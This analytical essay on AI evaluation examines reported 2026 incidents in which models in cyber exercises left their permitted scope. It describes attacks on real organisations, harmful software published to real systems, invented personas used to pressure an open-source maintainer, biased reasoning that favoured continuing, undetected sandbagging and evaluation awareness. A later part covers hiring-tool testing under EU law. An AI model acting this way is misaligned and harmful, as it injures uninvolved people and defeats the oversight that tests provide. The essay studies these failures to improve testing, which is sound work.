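A benchmark could include some of these decisions without becoming much harder to mark. Open-source projects keep records of both accepted and rejected requests, often with the maintainer's reasons. A tester could mix the two and give credit for recognising which changes the project didn't want. For research, the tester could show an agent the same failed experiment twice, once with 100 hours left and once with two. Writing up the failure might be sensible with two hours left, but doing so with 100 hours left would be giving up too soon.

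## Whether a system can tell a test from real use

Test designers decide in advance whether a change is worth making in a coding benchmark and whether an attack is allowed in a test of hacking skill. The usual hacking test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data (the "flag"). Breaking in is correct there, but doing the same to a real organisation without its permission is wrong and usually a crime. An agent that attacks only with permission can get the same score as one that attacks whatever it can reach.

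The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs larger exercises on "cyber ranges", simulated networks built to resemble real ones. One range takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human professional would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, became the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 in May, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Safety News*. Each version had only ten attempts, so the difference could easily be chance, but both results are good evidence of skill. Neither is evidence about whether the model would stay out of a network it had no permission to enter, because the score measures only progress towards the flag.

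### Exercises that reached real targets

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations without permission. The exercises came from an outside partner, Irregular. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

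In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. The model broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon the task. Anthropic has analysed this case less closely than the others, but it suggests that any test of judgement needs to give the agent a way to stop if stopping is the right decision.

AISI described an incident of its own in its August *Incident Report*. It had run seven models on two ranges, 122 times in all, and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of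 the 19 actions had caused real harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are rough, partly because the runs were not independent. Some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

The test's design contributed to the result. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but hadn't told them what else they could use it for. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. But OpenAI (2026) reports that the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several off-limits systems. Few employers would think to tell a human security contractor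 not to deceive strangers, and AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Unclear instructions are therefore only part of the explanation.

In all of these tests, the developers' filters for blocking cyberattacks were off, because the testers wanted to measure the models' full ability. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did in the tests. That is reassuring about the public product, but the safeguards don't improve the models' own decisions.

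### What the models wrote about their targets

One explanation is that the models mistook real organisations for parts of the exercise. Anthropic mostly took this view in July and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. But the models' written reasoning, as Anthropic described it at the time, was less uniform than that:

| Model | What it wrote about the target | What it did next |
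|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The company is real. In two runs, it added that the company must be part of the exercise | Continued the attack in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | The plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but this is a simulation | Published harmful software that 15 real systems ran |
| Internal research model (one run) | The targets are simulated. Much later, it wrote that one of them was real | Stopped |

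Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real, but it assumed it had permission to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target and the exercise machine could reach it. In September, Anthropic reported that when it restarted these runs partway through and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Its decision did depend on permission, but only once someone had added clues about it, much as a payments assistant might respect a fraud flag that someone has written into the request.

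The Mythos 5 case is more troubling. The model thought it was in a simulation partly because the year on the computers was 2026, which was correct. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the rest of the run, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Mythos 5 could therefore interpret the evidence well enough in isolation, but interpreted it differently when the correct interpretation would have interfered with its task.

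Anthropic also restarted the run from various points and changed the evidence about whether the system was real. When the signs that it was real were clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original run, it had responded to some of these signs by noting that its next step would work whether the system was real or simulated.

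Anthropic now attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence in whatever way favours continuing, and "recklessness", which means pursuing a task even when this could do harm. It also concedes that its claims in July about what the models believed were too strong, because its only evidence was what they had said. OpenAI made a similar claim in August, when it said that one of its models had attacked a real website in another exercise built by Irregular, "mistaking it to be part of the simulated environment". This may be true, but OpenAI's post doesn't describe the model's reasoning, and Anthropic's experience is a good reason to want to see it.

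The internal research model looks best in the table because it stopped when it realised the target was real. It had spent a long time checking whether it was on the real internet and had decided it was on a complete copy. But when Anthropic replayed the run, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

In October AISI published its own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the July exercise as a closed simulation. The researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would do harm. The model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less pronounced results.

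The researchers also edited the summary to say clearly that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not lower the rate of attack. When the model reasoned badly about whether the target was real, it always concluded that the target was simulated. Honest confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction.

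The targets in AISI's rebuilt exercise were simulated, so the model's conclusion was true even when its argument was bad. But arguments this poor would also have led it to conclude that a real person was simulated, and to carry out the same attack.

Unambiguous evidence stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's experiment, but a plain statement in the summary did not stop it in AISI's. The two investigations studied different incidents, and a model may be influenced less by a sentence in a summary than by what it finds on the network.

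### How sure a system would need to be

It is still unclear what Mythos 5 "believed", if that word applies to a language model. In August, AISI was uncertain about when the agent had understood that it was acting on real people, and the later experiments show that its statements are unreliable evidence of what it believed. But even a sincere belief that it was probably in a test would not have justified the attack, so its decision can be judged without settling this question.

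Suppose that capturing the flag in a test is worth B, attacking a real organisation does harm H, and the chance that the target is real is r. If the attack has no value when the target is real, it is worth making only when:

(1 − r)B > rH, which means r < B / (B + H)

If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the agent should proceed only if r, the probability that the situation is real, is below about 1%. An agent that is 90% sure it is in a test should therefore stop or ask somebody. This calculation may even be too permissive, since it lets the benefit of a successful test outweigh a small risk to people who never agreed to it.

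A competent agent doesn't need to be especially good at telling tests from real use, as long as it acts properly when it can't tell. In a security exercise, that usually means checking whether the target is on the list of permitted systems. Similarly, a payments assistant that receives a request odd enough to be a test should still check the account for a fraud flag, because genuine requests sometimes look odd too.

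### When a system recognises the test

A system that correctly recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in real use. Evaluation awareness is when a system identifies its situation as a test, rightly or wrongly. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run.

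Models can also learn a lot from the setting of a test. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A small amount of evaluation awareness has little effect on what a test can show, but a large amount can make a good score almost worthless. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, and S its overall rate of good behaviour. If it always behaves well when it recognises the test, its rate of good behaviour in the remaining runs is:

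(S − a) / (1 − a)

A model might behave well in 95% of test runs, including every run it recognises as a test. If it recognises 2% of the runs, it behaves well in 94.9% of the rest. If it recognises 20.6%, that rate is still 93.7%, but at 80% it falls to 75%. If it recognises 95%, it behaves badly in every run it takes to be real. These figures assume the worst case, since a model may behave just as well when it doesn't suspect a test. But the score can't rule it out, and adding more runs of the same kind would not help.

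This makes test results a weaker guide to real use even when the tasks are realistic. A tester could recreate an accounts office with genuine invoices and the right proportion of flagged accounts, and still give the test away through a user name or an empty email history. The score would then measure how the assistant behaves when it has reason to think it is being tested.

Measuring awareness is difficult because testers often rely on what the model writes down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a broader behaviour called "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning is about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI separates this from "oversight gaming", in which the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. The distinction is useful because a model that remarks on a test but then does the task normally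 has not undermined the result.

The same document reports that Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model when it came out in September 2026, has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected. These conditions were artificial, and OpenAI's other tests found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. Still, a drop in remarks about testing could now mean either that models recognise fewer tests or only that they write about them less.

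Recognizing a test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and ran newer models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Whenever the two newer models did so, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. If they act this way only when they believe they are in a simulation, the test could overstate how dangerous they would be in real use.

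How much more dangerous the models are depends on how often they mistake real targets for simulated ones. Suppose a model calls the target simulated in 60% of test runs and attacks in half of those, which gives the 30%. If it mistook only 4% of real targets for simulated ones, it would attack 2% of real targets, but if it mistook 60%, it would attack 30%. Anthropic's test can't distinguish between these possibilities, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

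AISI's October investigation raised the same difficulty. According to Anthropic figures reported in Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the original run, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. A buyer would want to know which, because only better training would be likely to help outside a test.

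### Testing whether a system stays within bounds

Testers can measure restraint directly, and some now do. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and lacked a permitted solution. It has since added a misconfigured exercise in which the only way to get the flag is to leave the agreed scope, so the right decision is to stop. As with the fraud flag, this test works best in a pair, in this case with an exercise that has a permitted solution.

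Tests of restraint can disagree, however. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its assigned target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's work, and its monitors raised 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra did better than Sol in both tests, but it had a perfect result only in the first.

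By contrast, AISI reported on 28 September that in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters off.

Skill may explain part of the reversal, because the percentages count only completed attacks. If both models tried to attack in 30% of runs but Sol usually failed partway through, Sol would look much more restrained without having made better decisions. Reporting attempts separately from completed attacks would show whether this happened. The tests also presented different temptations, and a model that stays away from a neighbouring machine may still interfere with a stranger's software if that is the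 only route to the flag.

These tests are still useful even though they disagree. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that Astra had improved on the kinds of task it tested, and AISI could reasonably conclude that at least one serious kind of misbehaviour had become more common. Neither result supports a general claim that Astra respects limits. OpenAI revised its system card on 9 September to warn that an absence of observed failures does not show that a system is reliable across settings.

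### Realism and its costs

More realistic tests should reduce evaluation awareness, and some evidence suggests that testers can build them. An earlier AISI study tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. According to Nexairi, the study found no confirmed sabotage, and the models could not reliably tell the scenarios from real use, though the study had significant limitations. Such a result is stronger evidence than the same result from models that knew they were being tested.

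But making tests realistic also creates problems. AISI had given its agents internet access partly to make the exercise more like a real attack, and the agents used that access to reach real people. Anthropic also points out that security exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing target is not clear evidence that the target is real. This evidence gets weaker as tests become more convincing. A clear list of permitted systems avoids this problem, because an agent can follow it without deciding whether it is in a test. Anthropic thinks such a list would probably have kept its models off the internet.

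Some behaviour seems to change little with whether a model thinks it is being tested. Mythos 5 attacked at a similar rate after AISI told it that its target was real, so its behaviour in a simulation was probably a good indication of how it would behave outside one. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even if the model has written that everything is simulated. This is sound advice, particularly when the model has poor reasons for thinking so. It is less useful when a model behaves well, since the model may have passed only because it recognised the test.

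Testers can check whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test by keeping the task the same and varying the signs that it is a test. One version might mention an exercise, another might look like ordinary work, and a third might include evidence that the people affected are real. If the model behaves equally well in all three, its good behaviour probably doesn't depend on recognising the test. If it behaves well only when the exercise is obvious, the tester has found a problem that could otherwise first appear in real use.

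The company with the payments assistant can go further because it can test in a real office. It could add invented requests, including several from flagged accounts, to the assistant's ordinary queue and have a separate control hold every payment until a person has checked it. The assistant would have little basis for telling the invented requests from the real ones, and a wrong release would cost the company nothing.

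## Putting context back into a test: a hiring tool and EU law

An employer rarely finds out that its hiring software turned away the best applicant, because that person goes to work somewhere else, whereas a company can find out within days that its software released a payment to a fraudster. Anyone testing a hiring tool therefore has to decide beforehand what a good decision would look like and what evidence would show it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a way to do this called context specification, which turns people's vague concerns about a particular workplace into named things that an evaluator can measure.

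The example is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees, which hires Rail Operations Controllers across 20 regions. The posts are safety-critical, and HR staff must process many applications quickly. An outside vendor offers a tool that ranks applicants and includes a chatbot that staff can ask about any of them. The vendor promises faster and more consistent shortlisting.

The operator is invented, and Holmes and colleagues report no measured benefit from the process, such as better hires or time saved. All three work in consulting and evaluation, so they have a professional interest in persuading organisations that this kind of work is necessary. The example illustrates how the process is meant to work but doesn't show whether it is worth the effort.

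### From staff concerns to evidence

The evaluators start by finding out how the operator hires people now. They collect its recruitment policies and the vendor's documents, then map each step from application to shortlist. A language model can help search the paperwork, but it won't find the unwritten shortcuts that busy staff take. To find these, the evaluators interview HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders, and watch some HR staff try the tool in a mock-up of their normal work.

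In the example, this produces four concerns. The evaluators name each one and ask what evidence would bear on it. Holmes and colleagues call evidence "in silico" if it can come from the tool's outputs alone, and "in situ" if it requires watching people use the tool. They leave the final choice of measures to a later stage, so the evidence in this table only illustrates what an evaluator might choose.

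| Concern | Name | Evidence from outputs alone | Evidence from use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tool save time or create rework? | Productivity | How often the chatbot's summaries contain errors | Hours spent per vacancy, including time spent checking the tool |
| Do staff rely on it too much and lose skills? | Over-reliance | Very little | Whether staff notice when the ranking is wrong |
| Does it shift liability to frontline workers? | Accountability | Whether the tool keeps a record of its reasons | Who has to answer for a bad shortlist |
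| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity | Whether an applicant's rank changes with the name alone | Who gets interviews and jobs |

Output tests are easy to run, and they are enough to answer some questions. A tester could change the names on a thousand applications overnight and see whether the ranking changes. But testing more applications would not show whether a tired member of staff ever reads past the tenth applicant.

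The findings go into a Context Brief, which does a similar job to the BenchmarkCards proposed for medical tests but starts from the workplace instead of the benchmark. The rail operator's brief records that HR staff can accept a ranking, override it or refer it to someone else, and that they mostly consult the chatbot about borderline or surprising applicants. It also records that staff increasingly trust whoever is ranked at the top.

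The brief then describes how the tool could lead to a bad shortlist. Busy staff may accept the ranking without checking it. The chatbot's summary may influence how they read the application afterwards. The ranking may also reward skills other than managing disruption, which a controller has to be good at.

### What an accuracy score would have missed

Suppose the vendor reports that its tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 90% of past applications. If those recruiters were mostly filling office jobs, the score is weak evidence that the tool can identify people who could keep trains running after a signal failure. Even if they were hiring controllers, they may have preferred people with tidy careers and well-written applications, in which case the tool would have learned to match that preference rather than to identify good controllers.

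The accuracy score also doesn't measure what staff do with the ranking. Suppose the tool shortlists 20 people, four of them unsuitable. Staff who read the applications before looking at the ranking might remove three of the four, leaving one to reach the interview. Staff who start with the chatbot's summaries might remove only one, leaving three. The tool and its accuracy score are the same in both cases.

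If shortlists got worse after the purchase, the operator might blame the model and pay for a more accurate one. Holmes and colleagues warn about this kind of mistake, where people attribute to the model an effect of the workload or the way staff use it. Asking staff to read the applications first might help more than a better model.

The missing evidence listed in the brief includes how often staff override the ranking, in which direction, and whether anyone records overrides at all. An override rate of 2% could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking it. To find out which, the operator could have a second group shortlist the same applicants without seeing the ranking. If staff only ever move people down the list, they are probably looking only at the top.

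### Trials that several employers could share

A mid-sized employer may not have the staff to run this sort of study. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) describe the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), a shared service that would run trials for many organisations. Holmes and colleagues wrote their paper as part of the same project.

FRAME's most useful idea is to run each scenario with and without people. Panel participants work remotely on a realistic task, using the AI system however they like. They report what happened, including when they got confused, worked around a bad answer or gave up. A script also gives the system the same task with no person involved. Human raters and a language model then classify both sets of results by the same criteria.

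For the hiring tool, the scripted run might show that the chatbot summarises applications accurately, while the panel stops reading them once it has the summaries. The evaluator would then know that better summaries won't solve the problem. Waters calls the variation in how people use a system "user entropy". Schwartz and Waters argue that ordinary benchmarks treat this variation as noise, although it can determine whether a deployment succeeds.

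To protect private data, however, FRAME recreates the work outside the employer's office with invented scenarios and, where necessary, recruits people with the right background, such as qualified nurses. Schwartz and Waters call this evidence "in situ", but it comes from a good simulation. A panelist who shortlists 20 imaginary controllers doesn't have 300 more applications waiting and won't have to work with whoever gets the job. If people rely on the ranking because they are short of time, the panel may miss the problem unless the scenario reproduces that time pressure.

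The paper sets out a plan and reports no results from the trials. It groups the planned measures into six families, from how much people use a system to its effects on society, but leaves the exact formulas for later. Civitaas Insights, where both authors work, manages FRAME partly as a paid service, with sponsors paying for trials and for access to detailed results. According to the paper, sponsors can pose questions but have no say over the methods, the analysis or what gets published.

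The FRAME paper also reveals a weakness in the rail example. The four concerns that the rail operator's staff supposedly raised appear in it almost word for word as questions that any decision-maker might ask, and none of them mentions trains. The most valuable item in the example, the possible mismatch with disruption management, comes from the brief rather than from those concerns. An evaluator who measured only productivity, over-reliance, accountability and fairness could fail to ask whether the tool picks good controllers.

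### How EU law divides the question

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for testing powerful models and testing tools for particular uses. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these include models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the article requires developers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to include adversarial testing.

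Paragraph 6 of the official text, the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires testing to ensure that a high-risk system performs consistently for its intended purpose. Under paragraph 8, the provider must test the system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit that purpose, so the provider can't run the test first and then choose the measure that makes the tool look best.

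Hiring tools fall under Article 9 because point 4(a) of the Act's Annex III lists systems for recruiting or selecting people. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives automated job matching and ranking as an example. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports that under the draft guidelines a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a person makes the final choice.

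| | Article 55 | Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must test | The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The provider of a high-risk system |
| What the test is evidence for | What the model can do, and what harm people can get it to do | Whether the system works consistently for its intended purpose |
| What it leaves open for the rail operator | Whether a tool built on the model ranks controllers well | Whether the tool suits these posts and these staff |
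| When the duty applies | Since 2 August 2025 | From 2 December 2027 for hiring tools |

The Article 55 date comes from the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The date for hiring tools comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, an amendment published in July 2026 that postponed the high-risk duties. For AI in products already covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as AI used as a safety component, those duties now apply from 2 August 2028.

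According to the amendment, technical standards and the national bodies needed to apply the rules were not ready in time. Until the standards arrive, vendors will have less guidance about which measures and thresholds are good enough. A hiring tool on the market before December 2027 will come under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A publicly owned rail operator would need legal advice on whether this exception covers its tool.

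The division between the two articles is sensible because a model's developer can test whether the model helps people write malicious code, but can't visit every employer that might use it to sort applications. If the rail operator's chatbot runs on such a model, a good result under Article 55 may reassure the public about some serious dangers, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot describes a controller's experience fairly. Article 55 also requires developers to assess systemic risks that arise from the model's use, so the law doesn't confine them to testing it in isolation.

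Article 9 is more relevant to the rail operator's question but doesn't fully answer it. The vendor must do the testing, and it may sell the same tool to hundreds of employers. Paragraph 5 requires the vendor to consider the "presumable context" of use and how much training its customers are likely to have. Paragraph 7 allows testing in real-world conditions but doesn't require it. The vendor could therefore test the tool thoroughly for its stated purpose without trying it on this operator's applicants, or with staff who have as much to read as the operator's.

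Whether a test seems suitable depends largely on how narrowly the vendor states the tool's purpose. Average results across many occupations might look like a suitable measure for "ranking job applicants", but a test that ignores disruption management would be hard to defend if the purpose is "ranking applicants for controller posts". Before buying, the rail operator could ask for the stated purpose, the measures and the thresholds, and compare them with its own brief.

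### Whether the list of contexts ever ends

No test can contain every context. The operator can test for controller posts, but the work may differ between its 20 regions, and the rules or the staff may change next year. Adding context narrows the gap between a test and real use but doesn't close it. It also costs more than running a benchmark, and the result may be useless to the next employer.

Holmes and colleagues concede much of this. Many organisations lack people who can run the process, and their internal documents are often incomplete or out of date. Nobody has yet shown how well the approach transfers between sectors.

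A good reply is that the tester needs to include only the context that changes the correct decision. The colour of the office walls is context in the everyday sense, but it doesn't affect who should get the job. Skill in managing disruption is a harder case, and it shows how far this reply holds.

Two hypothetical applicants, Asha and Ben, each have eight years' experience. Asha has dealt with breakdowns in a control room, and her application is short and badly laid out. Ben has planned timetables, and his application is excellent. The tester asks several experienced controllers to rank the two for a post managing live disruption, then for a post planning next year's timetable. If they put Asha first for the live post and Ben first for the planning post, the type of work changes the correct decision and belongs in the test.

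Testers can then give the tool the same kind of three-version test as the adviser in Maya's case. Switching the duties in the job description should reverse the tool's ranking, and changing only the office's street address should not. A tool that ranks applicants by how well they write would put Ben first in all three versions and fail.

The work is modest and grows more slowly than the objection suggests. Suppose the brief lists ten facts that might matter, each with two possible values. Testing every combination would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of a case. Testing the original and then changing one fact at a time takes 11. Also changing every pair of facts adds 45, for a total of 56. The controllers could shorten the list further by removing facts that never change their answers. The test would still miss a problem that appears only when three facts change together.

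A more serious weakness of the reply is that somebody has to think of a fact before anyone can test it. Disruption management is in the brief because Holmes and colleagues put it there. A real operator might interview only its HR staff and never hear about it. A tester can use the rule about correct decisions to choose what to leave out, but not to show that the list of facts is complete. However, the operator can add to the list whenever controllers disagree with the tool about a real applicant, by looking for the fact that explains the disagreement and building a new pair of cases around it.

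The rule still works for time pressure if the operator applies it to its own decisions about how to use the tool, as well as to the tool's decisions about applicants. Time pressure matters a great deal in the brief. It doesn't change whether Asha or Ben would be the better controller, but it does change whether staff should see the ranking before they read the applications. Showing the ranking first may do no harm with ten applications a day, but with 200, staff may read little else. Deciding when to show it requires watching staff at work.

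The cases about Asha and Ben would be useful at any other railway where experienced controllers gave the same answers, which a new operator could check in an afternoon. A shared service such as FRAME could keep a stock of such cases and spread the cost of writing them. The finding about time pressure is less likely to carry over because it depends on how many applications each person has to read and what the managers expect, so another railway would probably have to observe its own staff.
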